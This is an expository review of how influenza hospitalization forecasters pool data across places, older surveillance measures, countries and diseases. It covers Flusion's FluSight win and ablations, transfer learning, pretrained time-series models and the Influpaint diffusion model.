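*Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a global model built for the 2023–24 FluSight challenge. Hospitals had been reporting flu admissions to the federal system since 2020, but flu was very rare in the first two winters. That left only one normal flu season, which isn't enough to show how much seasons differ.

The researchers therefore added past seasons of two older measures, ILI+ and the rate of laboratory-confirmed flu admissions in FluSurv-NET, a network of selected hospitals. They left out the 2009 pandemic and the two winters with little flu. They also left out the older measures' figures for the current season, so they did not have to deal with different reporting delays.

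To make the three measures comparable, they transformed each place's figures in four steps:

1. Convert admissions to a rate per 100,000 people. (The other two measures are already rates or percentages.)
2. Take the fourth root, which makes the size of random variation more similar in quiet and busy weeks.
3. Divide by the 95th percentile of that place's values for that measure.
4. Subtract the place's mean for that measure.

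Suppose a state with 2 million people has 20 admissions this week, or 1 per 100,000. The fourth root of that rate is 1. If the 95th percentile on this scale is 1.6, dividing by it gives 0.625, and subtracting a mean of 0.5 leaves 0.125. Now suppose the state's ILI+ was 0.0625% in a week ten years ago, which has a fourth root of 0.5. If the 95th percentile for ILI+ is 0.8 and the mean is again 0.5, that week also has a value of 0.125. The model can then use what happened to ILI+ after that week as an example of what might happen to admissions now.

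The model predicts the change in the transformed figure. If it predicts a rise of 0.25, the state's new value is 0.375. Reversing the steps gives a fourth root of 1.4, which is a rate of 3.84 per 100,000, or about 77 admissions.

Flusion's main component uses gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree reduces the errors left by earlier ones. Ray and colleagues fitted a separate set of trees for each of the 23 quantiles that FluSight requires. For the 90% quantile, the penalty per admission is nine times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when the forecast is the value that admissions have a 90% chance of staying below. The WIS is an average of such penalties, so the training objective closely resembles the score.

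The model has 114 inputs, including the measure, the place, its population, the week of the season, the number of weeks before or after Christmas, and how far ahead the forecast is. Most of the others describe the recent curve: its latest value, its averages over two and four weeks, its slope, and how fast the slope is changing. All of these come from the place being forecast. Ray and colleagues fitted each quantile 100 times, each time to a random 70% of the seasons, and took the median of the results.

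The full Flusion forecast averages the quantiles of three models. The first two are gradient boosting models that differ only in whether they include inputs for the current level of flu. The third is an autoregression, which predicts a state's hospital admissions from its admissions in the previous eight weeks and how close those weeks were to Christmas. Hospital admissions are its only flu data. Its 24 coefficients are the same for every state, because one winter of data from a single state would be too little to estimate them, but each state has its own noise variance.

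### First place in 2023–24

Flusion had the lowest average WIS in the challenge, at 29.6. The FluSight ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, had 35.5, and the next-best individual model had 35.6. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored the logarithms of the counts instead, and Flusion again came first, as the only one of 28 models to beat the ensemble.

Flusion's prediction intervals were slightly too wide. The 50% intervals contained the outcome 58% of the time and the 95% intervals 97% of the time. Flusion predicted the early rise in Florida, California and New York better than the ensemble did. But after the first peak it typically predicted that admissions would keep falling, and many northern states had a second peak in late February or early March.

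The season suited a model trained on past winters because, according to CDC, its timing and size were within the range of seasons before the pandemic.

### More places or more seasons?

Ray and colleagues then tested what had made Flusion accurate. The gradient boosting model on its own would also have won the challenge, with a WIS of 30.3, so combining three models was not the main reason. They retrained this model with less data and repeated the season's state forecasts, using only data available at each date:

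| Training data | WIS | Mean absolute error | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All places, three measures | 30.3 | 46.3 | 53% | 95% |
| One place at a time, three measures | 37.8 | 57.9 | 33% | 89% |
| All places, hospital admissions only | 41.5 | 63.7 | 36% | 84% |
| Forecast of no change | 48.5 | 67.9 | 28% | 89% |

Removing the other places raised the WIS by 25%, and removing the two older measures raised it by 37%. Both reduced versions did worse than the FluSight ensemble. The first result is among the clearest evidence that sharing across places helps, because the inputs and the fitting method stayed the same. It also shows that other places' histories alone help, since none of the versions used current figures from other places.

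Removing the older measures hurt the model more than removing the other places, which fits the argument that data from fifty states in the same season do not amount to data from fifty separate seasons. Without the older measures, the model had curves from about fifty states but only one normal winter, whereas without the other places it still had many winters from a single place.

However, the ablation probably overstates how much a forecaster with data from only one place would lose. A model with 114 inputs needs a lot of data, and Ray and colleagues used the software's default settings for every version. The single-place version's narrow 50% intervals suggest that it overfitted its few examples. A simpler model might have done better. With hospital admissions only, the autoregression scored better than gradient boosting (39.5 against 41.5), although both used data from all states.

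The researchers did not test a version with one place and one measure, so it is unclear how much the benefits of adding places and adding measures overlap. All the results also come from one winter, in which the states' errors were probably correlated.

Flusion's trees most often used the week of the season, followed by the state's population, the latest value, the forecast range and the distance from Christmas. They used the indicator for Puerto Rico fairly often and the indicators for all other places much less.

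### When corrections to the data did harm

Older measures may not be comparable from year to year. FluSurv-NET misses more patients in some seasons than in others because testing changes, so Ray and colleagues scaled up each season's rates using CDC's estimates of the true number of hospitalizations. They also used ILI+ instead of ILI.

Neither correction seems to have helped. A version with uncorrected FluSurv-NET rates and plain ILI had a WIS of 29.1, better than the corrected version's 30.3. The difference is small and comes from one season, so it is only weak evidence that the corrections made the forecasts worse. It does suggest that the training data need not measure exactly the same thing as the target. The model had already rescaled each series, and the older data probably helped by showing the typical shape of a flu curve.

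Removing the inputs for the current level worsened the forecasts more, raising the WIS to 33.9. Ray and colleagues had included the version without these inputs in their combined forecast partly because the current level might be misleading in an unusually large or small season. In 2023–24, including it made the combined forecast slightly worse.

### Two ways to use an older measure

Meyer, Lu and colleagues, in *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate Influenza hospitalizations*, estimated the missing hospitalization history instead. Nine states had long records of flu hospitalization rates. The researchers used these records to fit a regression that predicts the rates from ILI, then applied it to old ILI data from nearly every state. This added ten seasons of estimated hospitalizations. Florida and Puerto Rico had no ILI data, so their records remained short.

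The researchers also tried a separate regression for each of the nine states and matched each remaining state to a similar one of the nine. A single regression for all nine generally worked better, which is another small piece of evidence for pooling.

Their real-time forecasts combined several models trained on the extended records and ranked fourth of 20 teams in 2022–23 and second of 20 in 2023–24. We cannot tell from the rankings how much the estimated seasons contributed.

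Estimating the missing history lets a forecaster use any standard model, but it can hide differences between winters. The regression gives the typical number of hospitalizations for a given level of ILI, so a winter in which flu sent an unusually large share of patients to the hospital would look ordinary in the estimated record. Flusion skips the estimation and trains on each measure directly.

Flusion's ablation suggests that gradient boosting can be trained on less than two seasons of data if the forecaster pools states, although Meyer and colleagues argue that at least two seasons are necessary. The version trained only on hospital admissions had one normal season to learn from, and its WIS was still 14% lower than that of a forecast of no change.

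Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group followed Flusion's example and treated past ILI+ and FluSurv-NET data as additional observations of hospital admissions. Shemetov and Weber (2025) report in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* that this improved the score of Delphi's autoregression, but they don't say by how much. Training only on weeks from the same time of year also gave a large improvement.

### Later FluSight seasons

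Flusion did not come first in 2024–25. Delphi names PSI-PROF as the model with the best WIS.

Delphi's later analysis shows a tradeoff between using more history and using other kinds of data. The group built a second autoregression that used current emergency department visits. Records of these visits are short, so the model could not use the older flu measures. Measured by errors per 100,000 people, it would still have scored about 10% better than the forecasts Delphi submitted, which suggests that a recent second measure can make up for a good deal of missing history.

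Using final instead of provisional data would have improved the same model's score by about 20%. Flusion gained a similar amount from training on other places, although the models and seasons differ.

Delphi also tried a very simple kind of pooling, in which the forecast for every state was the range of past admission rates across all states at that time of year. This was quite inaccurate, but so was a version that used each state's own past rates. The main problem was probably that both ignored the current season, not that one of them pooled.

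CDC included Flusion among the national forecasts at the end of May 2026, so it also took part in 2025–26. Being included doesn't show how accurate its forecasts were, so its first place is still a result from one winter.

Rankings are a poor test of whether sharing information improves forecasts. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. It also found that teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, a relationship that was statistically significant in four seasons. A team's high rank may therefore reflect its experience as much as the data it pooled, so Flusion's ablations are better evidence about sharing than its win.

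### A new disease

When a disease is new, records from other places are the only extra data. They are more useful when outbreaks start at different times. Suppose a virus has been spreading for twelve weeks in New York and four weeks in Montana. Montana's data show only growth, but New York's may already show growth slowing. A model trained on both can use New York's data to forecast what might happen next in Montana. If the virus had instead reached every state four weeks ago, pooling data from all fifty would improve the estimate of early growth but still provide no example of a peak.

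Ray and colleagues cite research by Zou and colleagues, who trained models of influenza-like illness on data from several places together. Joint training helped when some places had little data and others had long records. A new disease creates the same imbalance if it reaches some places much earlier than others.

Flusion would need changes for this purpose. It divides each place's figures by their 95th percentile, but that percentile is not informative until the place has had a peak. In Montana's fourth week, the 95th percentile would be close to the latest figure, so the model would treat a small but growing outbreak as if it were near its peak. Growth rates would be easier to share, as they were in the network model of 28 European countries.

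The week of the season, Flusion's most-used input, could also be misleading. The gradient boosting models trained only on data from about October to early May, so they had no examples of a summer wave. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that relying on seasonal flu might hurt Flusion's performance in a pandemic, but they are somewhat reassured that a similar gradient boosting model performed strongly in forecasting COVID-19.

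In 2024–25, COVID-19 forecasters still had few past seasons to learn from and no older measure comparable to ILI+. Delphi reports an average WIS of 35.2 for the combined forecast that season, 37.8 for the best individual model, UMass-ar6_pooled, and 44.8 for Delphi's own submission. The UMass model's name suggests an autoregression pooled across places. Its result is encouraging, but we would need to compare it with the same autoregression fitted to each state separately to know whether pooling was the reason.

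Using data from past seasons clearly made Delphi's COVID-19 forecasts worse. Shemetov and Weber attribute much of the forecasts' poor score to the first week, when the forecast relied partly on typical levels for the time of year. Several states, including California, Florida and Texas, often had no clear winter wave that year, and the forecast greatly overestimated their admissions.

### Pretrained time-series models

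A pretrained model extends the idea of a global model to data beyond disease. Its developers train it on a large collection of time series, which may have nothing to do with health, and then apply it to flu. Pretraining can help only if flu curves share some patterns with the other series.

Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, compared 17 models on about twenty years of ILI data from the ten HHS regions and about three seasons of flu hospitalizations. They tried several kinds of data for pretraining, including

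- flu hospitalizations, for models that would forecast ILI,
- weekly COVID-19 deaths,
- hourly traffic on California roads, and
- M4, a collection of about 100,000 series from many fields.

Pretraining improved forecasts most at three and four weeks ahead, and when the pretraining data were closely related to flu. The best results came from a model that combines several pretrained forecasters, which the same group had developed earlier. Models adapted from large language models did worse than models designed for numbers. Jafari and colleagues suggest that one reason is the conversion of numbers into something like words, which can lose information about the height and slope of a curve.

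The researchers also excluded whole regions from training and then forecast them. This tests whether a rule learned in some regions works in another, which matters to a forecaster whose region has just begun collecting data. But it may be easier than forecasting a new winter, because the model may have trained on other regions' figures from the same winter. The study scored only single best guesses, so it provides no evidence on whether pretraining improves estimates of uncertainty.

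### Generating whole seasons

*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes Influpaint, a model that treats a flu season as an image. Each row is a state, each column is a week, and the brightness of a pixel represents the number of admissions. A neural network learns to remove random noise from images of flu seasons, so it can then start from pure noise and produce a new season in many small steps. To make a forecast, Influpaint keeps the observed weeks fixed and generates the rest. It repeats this 512 times to produce a range of possible outcomes.

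Each generated season covers all the states, so a forecaster can add them up to get a national total, as with Dante's random draws. But the generated states rise and fall together less than real ones do. Their average correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.83 in the real 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons. This could make a national forecast too confident, as Dante's was.

Because one image contains a whole country's winter, the shortage of seasons is obvious. The developers had only 20 images from surveillance data. They added 1,240 simulated seasons and tested different mixtures on state forecasts for the same two winters:

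| Training images | Total WIS | Increase over best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 30% real, 70% simulated | 647,816 | – |
| 70% real, 30% simulated | 704,939 | 8.8% |
| Real only | 707,704 | 9.2% |
| Simulated only | 724,125 | 11.8% |

Both mixtures contained the same images but repeated the real ones a different number of times. Twenty real seasons were more useful than 1,240 simulated ones, and using both gave the best result. In the COVID-19 experiments by Osthus, Murph and colleagues, networks trained only on simulations had done better than those trained only on real outbreaks. The results probably differ because past flu seasons resemble the next one much more closely than older respiratory outbreaks resembled COVID-19.

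The developers added variety to the training images by rescaling the size of seasons and randomly varying the counts, among other changes, but this generally made forecasts worse. Rescaling had been essential to the empirical Bayes method of Brooks and colleagues, which had no simulated seasons to widen its range of curves.

When the developers reran the finished model on past seasons, it ranked fifth of 33 models in 2023–24 and eighth of 43 in 2024–25. Its WIS was lower than the FluSight ensemble's by 6% in the first season and 19% in the second. However, the rerun model used final figures for the weeks already observed, while the other models had used provisional ones. An earlier version that forecast in real time ranked 24th of 27 in 2023–24.

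Influpaint's real-time results for 2024–25 are harder to interpret because it had the lowest average WIS of 36 models but ranked eleventh on relative WIS. Eleventh is probably the fairer rank, since relative WIS is designed to compare models on the same forecasts, while a plain average can favor a team that skipped difficult weeks or places. Delphi named another model, PSI-PROF, the best that season, perhaps because it counted a different set of forecasts.

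Influpaint's prediction intervals were also far too narrow. Its 50% intervals contained the outcome only 15% of the time, and its 90% intervals 53% of the time. Its good average score must have come from accurate central forecasts, since the score penalizes narrow intervals only slightly when the median is close to the truth. A hospital that planned only for the upper end of those intervals would often have been underprepared.

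### Several countries or several diseases

Training across countries requires a common scale, because national systems count different things. *Forecasting influenza incidence as an ordinal variable using machine learning* (Wang, Kwok and Riley, 2023) divides each country's ILI counts into ten equal levels, from zero to 10% above the country's highest count. If the highest count is 9,000, each level covers 990 cases, and a week with 2,000 cases is at level 3. The same level can therefore represent very different numbers of patients in two countries.

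Researchers trained a gradient boosting model on data from 32 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, from 2010 to 2017. The inputs were two earlier disease levels, the month and the season of the year. Compared with a forecast of no change, the model reduced the average error by 78% one week ahead and 62% four weeks ahead, with every level weighted equally. These gains are large, but the researchers compared the model with simple baselines, not with a separate model for each country. The scale for these levels also appears to use each country's highest count from the whole period, which forecasters would not have known earlier in the period.

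Different diseases can share information too, or at least a forecast. Hospitals need to know how many beds respiratory patients will occupy, whichever virus they have. Saha, Woo and Rennert (2026), in *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts*, compared two ways of forecasting total weekly admissions for flu, COVID-19 and RSV in South Carolina. One adds up separate forecasts for the three diseases, and the other forecasts the total directly. The mean absolute errors, in admissions, were:

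| Weeks ahead | Sum of separate forecasts | Direct forecast of the total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.1 | 80.6 | 19% |
| 2 | 200.1 | 200.1 | 0% |
| 3 | 205.7 | 184.0 | 11% |
| 4 | 217.6 | 156.1 | 28% |

These figures come from a retrospective test. In forecasts made before the outcomes were known, the direct method had a lower error at all four ranges, and the gains were again largest three and four weeks ahead.

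The result is the opposite of the one for norovirus in Berlin, where adding up forecasts for small groups generally worked better than forecasting the total. One possible reason is that Saha and colleagues modeled the three diseases separately, so their errors could add up, whereas the Berlin model forecast all its groups jointly. The advantage of forecasting the total directly may also not carry over to other states or years, because a model of the total is trained on past mixtures of the three diseases, and the mixture can change. In South Carolina it went from mostly COVID-19 in the early seasons to mostly flu at some later winter peaks.
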